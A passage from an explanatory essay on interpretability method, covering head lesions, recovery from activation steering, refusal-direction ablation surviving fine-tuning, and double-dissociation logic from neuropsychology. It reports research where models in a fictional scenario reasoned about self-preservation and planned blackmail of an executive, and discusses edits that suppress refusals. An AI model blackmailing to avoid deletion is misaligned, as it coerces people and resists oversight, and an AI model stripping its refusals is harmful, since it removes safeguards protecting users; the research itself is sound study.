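3. Drop heads from the set until dropping any one more would bring the probability to 0.5 or below.

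In 66 attempts, this produced 54 successful lesions of between 1 and 578 heads each. In Llama-2-13B-chat, zeroing any one of 1,305 of the 1,600 heads left the Cinderella story unchanged word for word, but zeroing a chosen set of 101 heads reduced it to fragments. The heads that left the story unchanged may still have contributed to it, because the models always chose the highest-scoring token, so a head could affect the scores without changing a word. In Qwen3.5-2B, by contrast, only 1 of 336 single-head lesions left the Cinderella story unchanged.

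The researchers acknowledge that two of the findings follow mostly from the search, which makes them weaker evidence than they seem that the heads work as a unit. In the 50 lesions with at least two heads, no head produced the target alone, but the search would have stopped at one head if the top-ranked head had been enough. Across all the lesions, leaving out a single head undid the effect for 4,484 of 4,600 heads, mostly because the search had kept dropping heads until it could drop no more without losing the effect.

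The heads in a set can all count as "needed" without interacting. Suppose the target probability starts at 0 and zeroing each head raises it by 0.1. The search stops at six heads, with a probability of 0.6. Leaving any one of them out lowers the probability to 0.5, so all six count as needed, even though they act independently and any other six would have worked equally well.

Some of the overlap between lesions also comes from the search method. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model and task shared 517 heads in total, about three times as many as expected by chance. Of these, 134 had no effect when lesioned alone in either search. Such heads tie in the ranking, and both searches added tied heads in layer order. Without these heads, the overlap is still well above chance, at 383 heads against an expected 156, though both searches still ranked heads using the same set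 of answers.

### Does restoring one head repair the model?

Another experiment depends less on the search. The researchers restored one head's normal output while the model read the prompt, and kept the rest of the lesion in place. For 83 percent of the heads in the median lesion, restoring that head alone was enough that the answer no longer counted as the targeted aphasia, judged by the target probability.

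However, an answer can stop resembling aphasia by getting worse. The classifier labeled 80 percent of these answers as scrambles and only 13 percent as normal speech. Removing a random direction from the residual stream also "undid" 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions, almost as many as the 53 for the direction associated with the targeted aphasia.

Measuring repair by correct answers gives a very different result. The researchers gave the models 15 short questions that tested comprehension and repetition. In 41 of the lesions, the model lost at least two answers it had previously got right. Restoring the best single head recovered at least half of the lost answers in only 10 of those 41, while restoring all the heads did so in 39. The researchers tried at most eight single heads per lesion on these questions, so they may have missed a better one in some of the larger sets. Correct answers are still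 the better measure of repair, because a scrambled reply cannot count as a recovery.

### Choosing which parts to suppress together

Testing every pair becomes impractical as the number of components grows. GPT-2 Small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads but about 680 million pairs of MLP neurons, and there are far more sets of three or more. Ranking components by their individual effects can miss important sets, because two interchangeable components can each have no effect when removed alone. In one search in Llama-2-7B-chat, the first set to reach the target had 740 heads. More than 560 of them had been tied in the ranking, so their order reflected their positions in the model rather than what they did.

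A better rule is to suppress the first component, keep it suppressed, and rank the others by how much they affect the behavior in the altered model. The components that support the behavior most are the best candidates for joint suppression, whether they were active all along or became active only after the first lesion. Wang and colleagues found their backup name movers this way. If suppressing both components reduces the behavior by much more than the sum of the two separate reductions, the components overlap.

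The components that most strongly oppose the behavior are also worth testing, particularly if the first lesion abolished it. If the behavior returns when the researcher suppresses one of these along with the first component, the first component was not the behavior's only source. In the Space Invaders network, this test would have identified the input from neuron −4, which does little harm unless the self-connection is removed.

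The researcher can base the ranking on direct effects, which can be computed for all components from one run of the altered model on each prompt. Early components act mainly through later ones, so the researcher can check them separately by lesioning each in turn while the first component stays suppressed. For the heads of GPT-2 Small, this takes at most 143 joint lesions. The researcher can then lesion the first component together with random partners of similar size and layer to measure how much of the extra loss comes simply from doing more damage.

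## Recovery during generation and after further training

Self-repair happens within one forward pass, but recovery can take longer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the model may return to a suppressed behavior partway through an answer even if its weights stay fixed. Further training can also bring the behavior back by changing the weights. Animals recover from brain lesions over hours or weeks, and it is hard to tell afterwards whether they are using the same circuit as before.

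### Silencing the visual cortex in three stages

Quintana and colleagues trained mice to lick when a striped patch appeared on a screen. They varied the patch's contrast and measured each mouse's detection threshold, roughly the contrast at which it notices the patch half the time.

Researchers removed the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side in seven mice. The mice's thresholds got much worse, then recovered substantially but not fully over about a week. The recovery could mean that V1 was merely permissive or that another area took over its function. Even the lasting part of the deficit is ambiguous, because these mice had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which sends input to V1.

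The researchers then used light to silence V1 reversibly in 13 other mice, in three stages:

1. For six days, they silenced V1 on a third of the trials. The mice did much worse on those trials.
2. For another six days, they silenced V1 for the whole session, which lasted about an hour, and left it alone for the rest of the day. The mice recovered.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The deficit returned on the first day.

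It is unclear how fast the mice recovered in the second stage. The main text reports a significant improvement by the first full day, but the statistics in a figure legend imply the opposite. The recovery is clearer by the sixth day, when thresholds were significantly better than on the silenced trials at the start of the third stage.

The third stage matters because the possible explanations make different predictions about it.

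| Explanation of the recovery | Effect of brief silencing in stage 3 |
|---|---|
| Another area detects the patch and adjusted to losing V1's background input | None |
| The mice permanently learned to rely on another area | None |
| The mice rely on V1 when they have it, and on another area only after V1 has been silent for a while | The deficit returns |

Only the last explanation predicts what happened. The first could also explain it if the adjustment wore off between sessions, while V1 was active, but then the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly. Their hit rates in the first fifth of a session were instead similar to those at the end of the previous one. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default source of information for this task and that other areas can substitute for it.

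The silencing was incomplete. In recordings from three mice, continuous light reduced V1's firing by about 76 percent, so the mice might have learned to use the weak signal that remained. The recovery after surgery makes this explanation less likely, because those mice had lost the tissue altogether.

Recovery may also depend on how researchers disable a brain area. Quintana and colleagues cite a study in which mice that could tell two tones apart regained the skill within hours of losing their auditory cortex, but not during equally long silencing. Slonina and colleagues also point out that rewarding correct responses on silenced trials can teach an animal another way to do the task, while rewarding it at random gives it less opportunity to learn one. A steered model gets no such feedback unless someone fine-tunes it after steering.

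### Restarting in the middle of an answer

Frozen models sometimes recover from steering within a single answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models simple questions while steering them toward an unrelated topic. They took the steering directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They added one feature's direction to the residual stream at every token, and tuned its strength so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average. Another language model split each answer wherever the steered model explicitly started over, with words like "wait, that's not right", and scored the attempts.

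In one case, Llama-3.3-70B explained how to calculate a probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote that it had made a mistake and began again. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75, although it still contained a stray reference to Snell's law, from optics.

Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered answers, and in 3.8 percent it both started over and improved. Four smaller models did so in less than 1 percent. No restarts occurred in 7,892 trials without steering. These figures exclude answers that drifted back to the question without comment. They also depend on steering strength, because weak steering leaves little to correct and strong steering produces gibberish.

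When a steered model restarts its answer, it may be reacting to its own off-topic text rather than detecting the steering. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers and had the same model continue them without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent in matched steered runs. About 95 percent of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about half under steering. So off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, and steering seems to make a successful restart less likely.

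After a restart, the model stays mostly on topic even though the steering continues. Its own recent text might keep it there. As a second control, McKenzie and colleagues compared the text that followed 447 restarts with two other steered continuations.

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Continuation with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of a clean, on-topic passage of matched length | 30.4 |
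| What the model wrote after restarting | 54.5 |

Compared with the first condition, scores were about 22 points higher with the clean passage and about 46 points higher after a restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model. Selection probably also contributes, because the paper counts an episode as resistance only if the later attempt scores higher. The last row therefore includes only answers that improved, while the other two include answers regardless of their score.

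McKenzie and colleagues also looked for features involved in restarting. They paired answers with the right and wrong questions and picked out 26 features whose activity differed between the two. Setting these features to zero reduced the share of answers with a restart from 7.4 to 5.5 percent. First attempts were about as good as before, and zeroing random features with similar activity did not reduce restarts.

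On 20 new questions, zeroing the 26 features lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0 to 3.8 percent, a difference of only three answers with about 240 in each condition. Some of the features are more active when the text is on topic, and zeroing only those also reduced restarts, so the features are not simply detectors of off-topic text. On the original questions, three-quarters of the restarts remained after zeroing, so the model must have other ways to produce them.

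This steering added an irrelevant topic, so the results apply to suppression only by analogy. An explanation of probability that describes people lying down is plainly wrong, and the model can respond to the error as it continues writing. A model steered not to refuse may write a fluent answer to the question it received, which leaves it less to correct. The harmful content might still prompt a refusal partway through, but McKenzie and colleagues did not test steering that suppresses refusal.

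### How steering affects later tokens

Steering at one token can affect later tokens in two ways. It can change which words the model writes, and the model then reads those words as it continues. It can also change the keys and values stored in the attention cache, which the model uses directly when it processes later tokens.

The effects of steering can last long after it stops. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, steered four models at only the last token of the prompt, or at five tokens starting there. Across five tasks, this often preserved much of the effect of steering the whole answer. In one example, they steered a model toward refusal at the last token of a request for drug synthesis instructions, and it wrote "Sorry" and went on to refuse without further steering. Brief steering could also change how a model formatted its final answer after a stretch of reasoning.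 Zhu and Zhu leave open whether the text or a persistent internal state carries the effect.

In at least one case, the cache seems to contribute little to the lasting effect of steering. *VERS* (2026) steers reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, to express less doubt. It ran 789 finished answers through a model twice, once with the steering edits and once without, keeping every token the same. The edited states in the cache had very little effect on later tokens, so the lasting effect must have come mostly from the text and from repeating the edits. In a separate test, with answers of up to 6,144 tokens, the effect did not fade, so a model does not necessarily recover over a long answer.

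A theory about prompts may explain why text sometimes undoes steering and sometimes prolongs it. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe a model's behavior as if it reflected a degree of belief in some concept, such as a persona. Steering shifts the initial belief, and examples in the prompt add evidence:

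log odds of the behavior = initial log odds + shift from steering + evidence from the context

Suppose the log odds start at 2 and steering subtracts 5. The log odds are then −3, a probability of about 5 percent. If each relevant sentence adds 1, three sentences raise the probability to 50 percent and six raise it to 95 percent, with the steering still on. In the experiments, evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples. At steering strengths left out of the fitting, the theory's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behavior of Llama-3.1-8B over five sets of questions about personas.

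Bigelow and colleagues put the examples in the prompt themselves, so applying the theory to text that a steered model writes is an extrapolation. If it does apply, successful steering should reinforce itself, because the model's own steered text becomes further evidence for the new behavior. This would explain why steering one token can be enough. A restart would counteract the steering by adding text that favors the original question.

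### Ideas that return after removal

Experiments on written reasoning come closer to suppression, although they edit text rather than activations. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) gave four reasoning models a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant learns that an executive is about to delete it and finds emails revealing the executive's affair. The researchers collected reasoning that ended in blackmail, cut it off before a chosen sentence, and had the model continue with a sentence that meant something else.

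The removed idea often came back later in the reasoning, so the researchers kept removing it and counted how many removals it took before it stayed away. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four removals, and their complete absence hardly changed the models' decisions. Plans for blackmail took more removals, but eliminating them had a larger effect. When the researchers measured the effect of a single removal and ignored whether the idea came back, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important.

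The weights were frozen, but the prompt still contained the facts that had led to each idea, so the model could arrive at it again. A behavior could likewise return later in an answer if steering suppresses it only at the start, and a researcher who scores just the opening would miss the recovery.

### Fine-tuning after steering

Glass and colleagues studied recovery through changes to the weights. They wrote steering into five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. One edit suppressed refusals and another shortened answers. They then fine-tuned the models on ordinary data, testing two kinds of training separately. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers and is trained toward those that a separate reward model scores highly.

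To measure how much of an edit's effect survived, they defined a preservation score:

P = (R_base − R_tuned) / (R_base − R_steered)

Here R is the share of 100 harmful requests that the model refuses, measured before the edit (base), after it (steered) and after fine-tuning (tuned). A score of 1 means the whole effect of the edit survived fine-tuning, and 0 means refusals returned to their original level. Llama-3.2-3B refused 97 percent of the requests before the edit, 8 percent after it and 63 percent after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Its score is (0.97 − 0.63) / (0.97 − 0.08) = 0.38, so fine-tuning removed 62 percent of the effect.

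| Model | Before edit | After edit | After SFT | After RLHF | P after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

On average, the edit lost 69 percent of its effect on refusals under SFT and 2 percent under RLHF. Glass and colleagues warn against reading this as a comparison of the two methods, because the data and settings differed. SFT ran for more than twice as many steps, at ten times the learning rate. It also trained the model directly on refusals, which they estimate made up about 0.1 percent of its 262,144 examples, or roughly 260. RLHF could reward a refusal only when the model wrote one, and the edited models seldom did.

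The score also depends on the baseline. SFT raised the refusal rate of the *unedited* SOLAR too, from 60 to 79 percent. With 0.79 as the baseline, SOLAR's score is (0.79 − 0.62) / (0.79 − 0.04), or 0.23, so some of the edit's effect survived, although the whole effect seems lost when the baseline is 0.60. The choice of baseline makes little difference for the other four models.

The other edit shortened brief answers from an average of 108 tokens to 61. After RLHF they averaged 59 tokens, compared with 96 for unedited models given the same training, so most of the shortening came from the edit. After SFT the average was 69 tokens, for a mean preservation score of 0.73, but the models varied widely. The three Llama models kept the whole effect and SOLAR lost all of it. Qwen3-14B lost most of it, but this was only about 10 tokens because its answers were short to begin with.

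Glass and colleagues think an edit fades when the training data opposes it, since the SFT data included refusals but few examples that directly opposed brevity. This fits the averages but does not explain why SOLAR and Qwen lost most of the brevity effect. The researchers also did not test the idea by varying the number of refusals in the data.

### Recovery without reversing the edit

Refusals returned even though fine-tuning reversed very little of the edit. Glass and colleagues measured the edited weights' strength along the steering direction. Fine-tuning reversed an average of 0.4 percent of the edit's change in that strength across all 20 runs, and about 1 percent in the runs where SFT brought refusals back.

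Strength alone could be misleading, because weights can regain some of it in a new pattern. Suppose the weights along the direction are (100, 0) before the edit and (0, 0) after it, and fine-tuning changes them to (0.1, 2). Their length is now 2 percent of the original, but they have moved only 0.1 percent of the way back. In the real models, fine-tuning changed the weights along the steering direction about three times as much as along random directions, but mostly in a pattern unlike the original one. Measured by how far the weights moved back toward their original values, fine-tuning reversed 0.09 percent of the edit on average and never more than 0.79 percent.

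Knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts, is a useful comparison. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found that fine-tuning on other tasks usually made some of the edits fail. More edits failed when they trained only the unedited layers than when they trained every layer. Training only the unedited layers leaves the edited weights unchanged, so an edit can lose its effect while remaining in place. But a failed edit does not necessarily mean that the old fact has returned, whereas Glass and colleagues observed the original behavior coming back.

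Two observations suggest that the refusals returned by an old route rather than a new one. A few hundred refusals among more than 260,000 examples were enough to restore much of the behavior, and the edited models still refused 6 percent of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so some way of refusing had survived. But the researchers did not compare these models with one that had never learned to refuse, so we don't know how many examples it takes to build a new route, and their data do not settle which route the refusals used.

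Nobody has shown that the recovered refusals depend on the unfamiliar pattern of weights along the steering direction, so the pattern does not establish that the refusals take a new route. Glass and colleagues measured only the matrices that contained the edit. Small changes elsewhere, such as in the weights that attention heads use to read the residual stream, might matter more. The researchers suspect that the refusals no longer depend on the original direction, but they did not test this.

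If refusals return after fine-tuning a model whose refusal direction was ablated, a researcher could ablate that direction again in the fine-tuned model. If the refusals stopped, they would depend on what fine-tuning had newly written along that direction. If they continued, the researcher could find the components that now support them and check whether those components already promoted refusal in the edited model before fine-tuning. That would suggest that training had strengthened an existing route. The speed of relearning is further evidence if the researcher also trains a model that never had the behavior, for comparison.

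## What a double dissociation shows

Most of the experiments so far measure one behavior. To argue that a component serves that behavior in particular, a researcher has to measure a second behavior for comparison. Neuropsychologists prefer a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first task but not the second, and another lesion does the reverse. They still disagree about how much this result proves.

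### Why a single dissociation is weak

Someone with a damaged knee may walk normally but be unable to run, because running puts more strain on the knee, which is still used in walking. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024) give this example in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* and point out that a single dissociation between mental tasks may likewise show only that one task is harder than the other. The neuropsychologist Tim Shallice imagined a patient who could read common words but not rare ones. Nobody would infer from this that the brain has a separate system for rare words, because rare words are simply harder to read.

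After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, the patient HM could not form new long-term memories but could still repeat six digits. Davies explains that this fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information passes through short-term memory on its way to long-term memory. On this theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs and something more, and the surgery could have removed only the extra part. HM's case alone therefore gave no reason to think long-term memory could work without short-term memory.

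Similarly, suppose a steering vector halves a model's accuracy on competition mathematics and leaves its accuracy on addition unchanged. The vector may affect something specific to hard problems, but perhaps any disturbance would have the same result. The researcher can check by adding random vectors of increasing length. If competition mathematics also fails first under those, the dissociation is little evidence that the chosen vector has a specific effect. Addition may also look more robust than it is, because the model can get somewhat worse at it before its answers become wrong. The researcher should therefore use a graded measure, such as the logit difference, for both tasks.

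### Teuber's argument

Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the double dissociation in 1955 to deal with this problem. Damage to both temporal lobes impairs people's ability to tell things apart by sight. If they can still tell things apart by touch, the reason could be that sight is more vulnerable to temporal damage. Teuber therefore asked for two patients:

- Patient A does normally on task 1 (touch) and badly on task 2 (sight).
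- Patient B, whose lesion is in a different place, does badly on task 1 and normally on task 2.

Davies sets out the argument from these patients roughly as follows:

1. A does badly on the sight task, so that task probably depends on an area that includes the site of A's lesion.
2. B does normally on the sight task, so this area probably does not extend to the site of B's lesion.
3. B does badly on the touch task, so touch is not simply the more robust of the two, and robustness does not explain why A kept it.
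4. The touch task therefore probably does not depend on the site of A's lesion.
5. By the same reasoning with the patients swapped, the touch task depends on an area that includes the site of B's lesion, and the sight task does not.

Teuber wrote that a double dissociation was needed for "conclusive proof" that a function is specific to an area. Lawrence Weiskrantz objected in 1968 that the conclusion does not follow logically. The third step is particularly doubtful, because the severity of the damage can affect which of two tasks is more robust.

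Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped the requirement that the lesions be in different places, because they wanted to identify components of the mind rather than areas of the brain. Their best-known pair is HM and KF. After a severe head injury, KF could recall only the first of two digits, but he learned new pairs of words normally. When Elizabeth Warrington told her colleague Shallice about KF, he replied that such a patient was "theoretically impossible". Together, the two cases suggested that information can reach long-term memory without passing through the short-term store for spoken words and digits.

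A steering experiment can meet Teuber's stricter definition because the researcher chooses the sites. Two attention heads are always different sites, but two directions can overlap. If the dot product of two unit directions is 0.8, ablating one of them removes 0.8², or 64 percent, of a signal that lies along the other. A researcher who claims a double dissociation between two directions should therefore report the overlap.

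### One resource and two levels of damage

Shallice showed that a double dissociation can appear when both tasks draw on a single resource, such as the working neurons in one system. In an invented example, damage reduces this resource by different amounts in two patients.

| Resource left | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (intact) | 100 | 100 |
| 60 (mild damage) | 70 | 90 |
| 20 (severe damage) | 50 | 20 |

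A patient with mild damage does better on task 2 than on task 1, and a patient with severe damage does the reverse. But the patient with mild damage outperforms the other on both tasks. As damage increases, performance on task 1 falls early and then levels off, while performance on task 2 stays steady at first and then drops sharply. These curves are enough to produce the pattern, called a resource artefact, without any component specific to either task.

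Requiring one normal score from each patient does not always solve the problem. Suppose 90 is the lowest normal score on both tasks. Patient A scores 91 on task 1 and 60 on task 2, while patient B scores 89 on task 1 and 100 on task 2. A then counts as normal only on task 1, and B only on task 2. But the difference between 91 and 89 could easily be chance, so B may be at least as good as A at both tasks.

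Shallice's remedy was to compare the two patients on each task instead of comparing each patient's performance across the two tasks. One patient has to do significantly better than the other on task 1 and significantly worse on task 2, a pattern called a crossover.

Differences in steering strength can produce the same artefact. Suppose a researcher tests vector A at a low strength and B at a high one, and gets the table's scores for mild and severe damage. The vectors might affect the same resource, so the researcher should test both over a range of strengths. If increasing A's strength eventually gives 50 on task 1 and 20 on task 2, as B did, the results so far are no evidence that the vectors affect different things.

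If the task 2 score is instead 85 at the strength where A brings the task 1 score to 50, the two vectors have different effects. Slightly increasing A's strength would produce a crossover, with scores a little lower under A than under B on task 1 and much higher on task 2. The researcher could miss this by comparing the vectors only at equal α, since the same α can do very different amounts of damage along different directions.

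### Two patients who rule out a single resource

Some real patients show a crossover. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives the scores of two people with acquired reading disorders. One read abstract words, such as "truth", better than concrete ones, such as "table", and the other read concrete words better.

| Patient | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
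| PW | 13% | 67% |

CAV read abstract words better than PW did, and PW read concrete words better than CAV did. A short proof shows that different amounts of one resource cannot explain this if more of the resource never makes either task worse:

1. CAV did better on abstract words, so CAV must have had more of the resource than PW.
2. PW did better on concrete words, so PW must have had more of it than CAV.
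3. Both cannot be true.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023) give a proof of this form in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, which is about how to measure whether people consciously see something. The proof's only assumption about the shape of the two curves is that neither ever falls as the resource grows. It also assumes that the differences in scores are real. Different researchers tested CAV and PW, so part of the crossover could come from the word lists if they differed in difficulty. Researchers who compare two interventions on a model can avoid this problem by using the same prompts for both.

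The proof fails if more of the resource improves one task and harms the other. Fluent readers, for example, find it hard to name the ink color of the word "red" printed in blue, so an injury that impaired reading could make this task easier. The same problem can arise with refusal. Suppose that adding a refusal direction makes a model refuse 99 percent of harmful requests and answer 10 percent of harmless ones, while removing it makes the model refuse 5 percent of harmful requests and answer 98 percent of harmless ones. The scores cross over even though both interventions act on the same direction. A researcher should therefore check that both scores rise or fall together when the strength of a single intervention changes.

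The proof also does not apply if two lesions differ in kind and not only in amount. In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan trained copies of one network to produce the past tenses of English verbs. They removed 80 percent of one copy's connections before training. They trained another on data in which the regular ending was often missing, to imitate a child who has trouble hearing it.

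| Network | Regular verbs | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 100% | 100% |
| Few connections | 75% | 22% |
| Missing endings | 38% | 97% |

The last two rows form a crossover, although all three networks had one system for both kinds of verb. Removing connections made it harder to learn the combinations of sounds that identify an exception, and omitting the endings gave the network fewer examples of the regular rule. The impairments were present from the start of training, so the experiment resembles a developmental disorder more than a stroke in an adult. It still shows that a single system remains possible even when a single resource has been ruled out.

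A steering researcher who zeroes a head in one condition and adds a vector in the other has the same difficulty, because any difference could come from the method or the target. Using the same method on both targets removes that ambiguity. The two lesions can still differ in other ways, so the researcher still needs the controls for size and layer.

### Reversed association

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, made two objections to inference from dissociations. First, a single process can mimic a double dissociation, as in a resource artefact. Second, researchers who look for dissociations assume selective influence, meaning that a lesion or other manipulation affects only one process. Dunn and Kirsner thought most psychologists would reject this assumption. Most tasks use several processes, so a researcher who waits for one task to be completely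 spared may miss real differences between the processes.

They proposed looking for a *reversed association* instead. Kadlec and van Rooij (2003), in *Beyond Existence*, define this as scores on both tasks changing in the same direction between one pair of conditions and in opposite directions between another pair. The two pairs may share a condition, and neither task has to be spared.

CAV and PW form a reversed association if we add healthy readers, who can read nearly all ordinary abstract and concrete words. Healthy readers score higher than either patient on both types of word, while CAV scores higher than PW on abstract words but lower on concrete ones. In a steering experiment, the unsteered model can serve as the healthy reader, so a crossover between two harmful interventions gives a reversed association without an extra condition.

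Whether a pattern excludes a single process depends on how that process affects the tasks.

| Assumed effect of more of the process | Does a crossover exclude a single process? | Does a reversed association? |
|---|---|---|
| It never harms either task | Yes | Yes |
| It steadily helps or steadily harms each task | No | Yes |
| It may help a task up to a point and then harm it | No | No |

The second row covers the refusal example. As the model moves along the refusal direction, refusals of harmful requests rise and answers to harmless ones fall. The two scores always move in opposite directions, so there is a crossover but no reversed association. The third row covers strong steering. A refusal vector may increase refusals up to some strength and then turn the output into gibberish, which lowers both scores, so the researcher would find a reversed association with only one vector. To avoid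 this, the researcher should measure each curve and use only the range of strengths over which it keeps rising or keeps falling.

A reversed association does not show that the underlying processes are independent. Dunn and Kirsner believed it did, but Kadlec and van Rooij disproved this with a counterexample. In a simplified version, process p fully determines process q, because q = −p². Task 1 depends on p + q and task 2 depends on p alone. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5 and then 0.9, performance on task 2 keeps improving, but performance on task 1 rises from 0.16 to 0.25 and then falls to 0.09. The two tasks form a reversed association even though q cannot vary independently of p.

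A counterweight in a language model could have this effect if it grew faster than the component it opposes, but not if both contributions change linearly, because their sum is then linear too. Ahmad and colleagues found roughly linear changes between normal operation and full inversion, so that range is safer than stronger doses for this kind of test.

### Plaut's reading network

Much of the later argument about double dissociations concerns small artificial neural networks, which researchers can train on a task and then damage. In 1995 David Plaut published "Double dissociation without modularity", based on a network he had built with Shallice. The network converted the spellings of 40 words into their meanings and then into their pronunciations.

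Each meaning was a pattern of features, and concrete words had more features than abstract words. Forward connections from the letters produced a first approximation of the meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" connections then refined. Words with many related features benefited more from the loop, while words with few features depended more on the first approximation.

Plaut damaged the network at these two sites. According to Davies, removing 20 percent of the forward connections severely impaired the network's performance on abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70 percent of the clean-up connections impaired concrete words more. The double dissociation arose because the network used both sets of connections for every word but relied on them to different degrees for abstract and concrete words.

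Teuber's argument leaves out the possibility that two components both contribute to both tasks, but in different proportions, so that partial damage to each can produce a crossover. A researcher who found the same pattern with two steering directions could say that one matters *more* for refusal and the other more for translation, but not that either serves only one task. The sizes of the lesions matter too, since Plaut had to remove a much larger share of the clean-up connections to get the opposite effect. Reporting results across the whole range of steering strengths would show whether the pattern depends on one favorable pair of values.

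### Why small networks can mislead

In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), John Bullinaria and Nick Chater seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained small networks to copy strings of eight binary digits, except that when the first four digits were all the same, the network had to flip the last three. The copying rule covered 224 strings and the exception covered 32. In one network with 16 hidden units (those between input and output), removing a single connection could produce a striking dissociation.

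| Connection removed | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exception |
|---|---|---|
| One connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

Each connection had a large influence on the output because the network was small, but neither performed an identifiable function of its own. Bullinaria reports that he and Chater later found that these effects disappeared in larger networks, where each unit contributes little. Only a single dissociation remained, in which damage harmed exceptions more than regular items.

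The remaining dissociation follows from how networks learn. If a partly trained network is learning to read "tint" aloud, training it on "dint" also improves "tint", because the same weight changes suit both words. Training it on "pint" makes "tint" worse. Regular items therefore reinforce each other and end up further from the point at which the network makes an error, so it takes more damage to lose them. Items were lost in much the same order under different kinds of damage, such as removing units or adding noise to the weights.

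Bullinaria estimates that avoiding these artefacts may take tens or hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. He suggests checking whether each unit's contribution is small compared with the total input to the unit it feeds. Language models are far larger than his networks, but size alone may not prevent the artefacts. When Cui and colleagues zeroed 1 percent of the weights in one model, its predictions became worse than uniform guessing. If a dissociation in a language model depends on a few components with very large contributions, the researcher should repeat the test with other components of similar influence.

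### A dispute partly about a word

Plaut's result is easier to reconcile with Bullinaria and Chater's than the papers' titles suggest. Plaut damaged two sites that contribute differently to the two types of word, while Bullinaria and Chater damaged networks whose hidden units all had much the same function. Bullinaria accepts Plaut's findings and says the only disagreement is over whether to call the two sites modules.

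The word "module" has no agreed meaning. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, a typical module is innate, hard-wired and closed to information from elsewhere. Coltheart's definition requires none of these properties. Plaut's sites count as modules if a module is any part that contributes more to one task than to another, but not if it must serve only one task. Bullinaria suggests avoiding the word and describing what each network does, which would also be sensible in research on language models.

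A more general question is whether random damage to a *single* site can produce both dissociations. Malharin and colleagues tested this in a simpler network, with 51 units for letters and 113 for features of meaning. They trained 10 networks, made 10 copies of each, and randomly removed 10 to 80 percent of the connections at one site. Damage to the connections from letters to meaning usually harmed performance on abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Damage to the connections among the meaning units almost always harmed performance on concrete words more.

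Malharin and colleagues call the first result a double dissociation without modularity. It is weaker than a crossover like that of CAV and PW, because they compared the two types of word within each damaged network and counted how many networks did better on each type. The average for abstract words is also noisier, since the vocabulary had only 20 of them and 60 concrete words, and the network is small enough for Bullinaria's objection to apply. The result still gives steering researchers a reason to repeat any random ablation many times, because one random half of a layer's heads may seem to serve task 1 and the other half task 2 by chance.

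### When frequency looks like function

Virginia Marchman's experiments on a network for English past tenses, published in 1993, seemed to contradict Bullinaria and Chater, because damage harmed regular verbs more than irregular ones. Bullinaria traces this to the training data, in which irregular verbs appeared up to 15 times as often as regular ones. Frequency and regularity both move items further from the point of error. The irregular verbs were harmed less because they were frequent, and Marchman had described an effect of frequency as one of regularity.

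Bullinaria reproduced the reversal in a network with 100 hidden units by presenting some irregular items 20 times as often as some regular ones. Mild damage harmed the rare regular items more, and severe damage harmed the frequent irregular ones more. This reversal is another resource artefact. With a frequency ratio of about 30, he obtained a full crossover, but only by balancing frequency against regularity and comparing the effects of removing units with those of removing connections.

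Frequency and irregularity also go together in real languages. Rare irregular words tend to fall out of use or become regular, so the irregular words that survive are mostly common ones. A neuropsychologist who compares regular with irregular words may therefore be comparing rare words with common ones.

Prompts for a language model can differ in the same way. Suppose a researcher compares refusals of drug requests, which may be common in safety training, with refusals of requests about an obscure type of fraud. An intervention that weakens all refusals equally could eliminate the fraud refusals and leave the drug refusals apparently intact. To guard against this, the researcher can match the two sets of prompts by how strongly the unsteered model favors refusing, measured by the logit difference. If the dissociation disappears after matching, it probably arose because the unsteered model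 was already closer to complying with one set.

### Shared systems with a few specific parts

Researchers can conclude too much even from a genuine crossover. In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater (2003) imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another with the opposite problem. It would be wrong to conclude that people have separate digestive systems for the two foods, which share almost the whole system and differ only in a few chemical processes. A double dissociation can be arbitrarily extreme even if the parts specific to each task are tiny.

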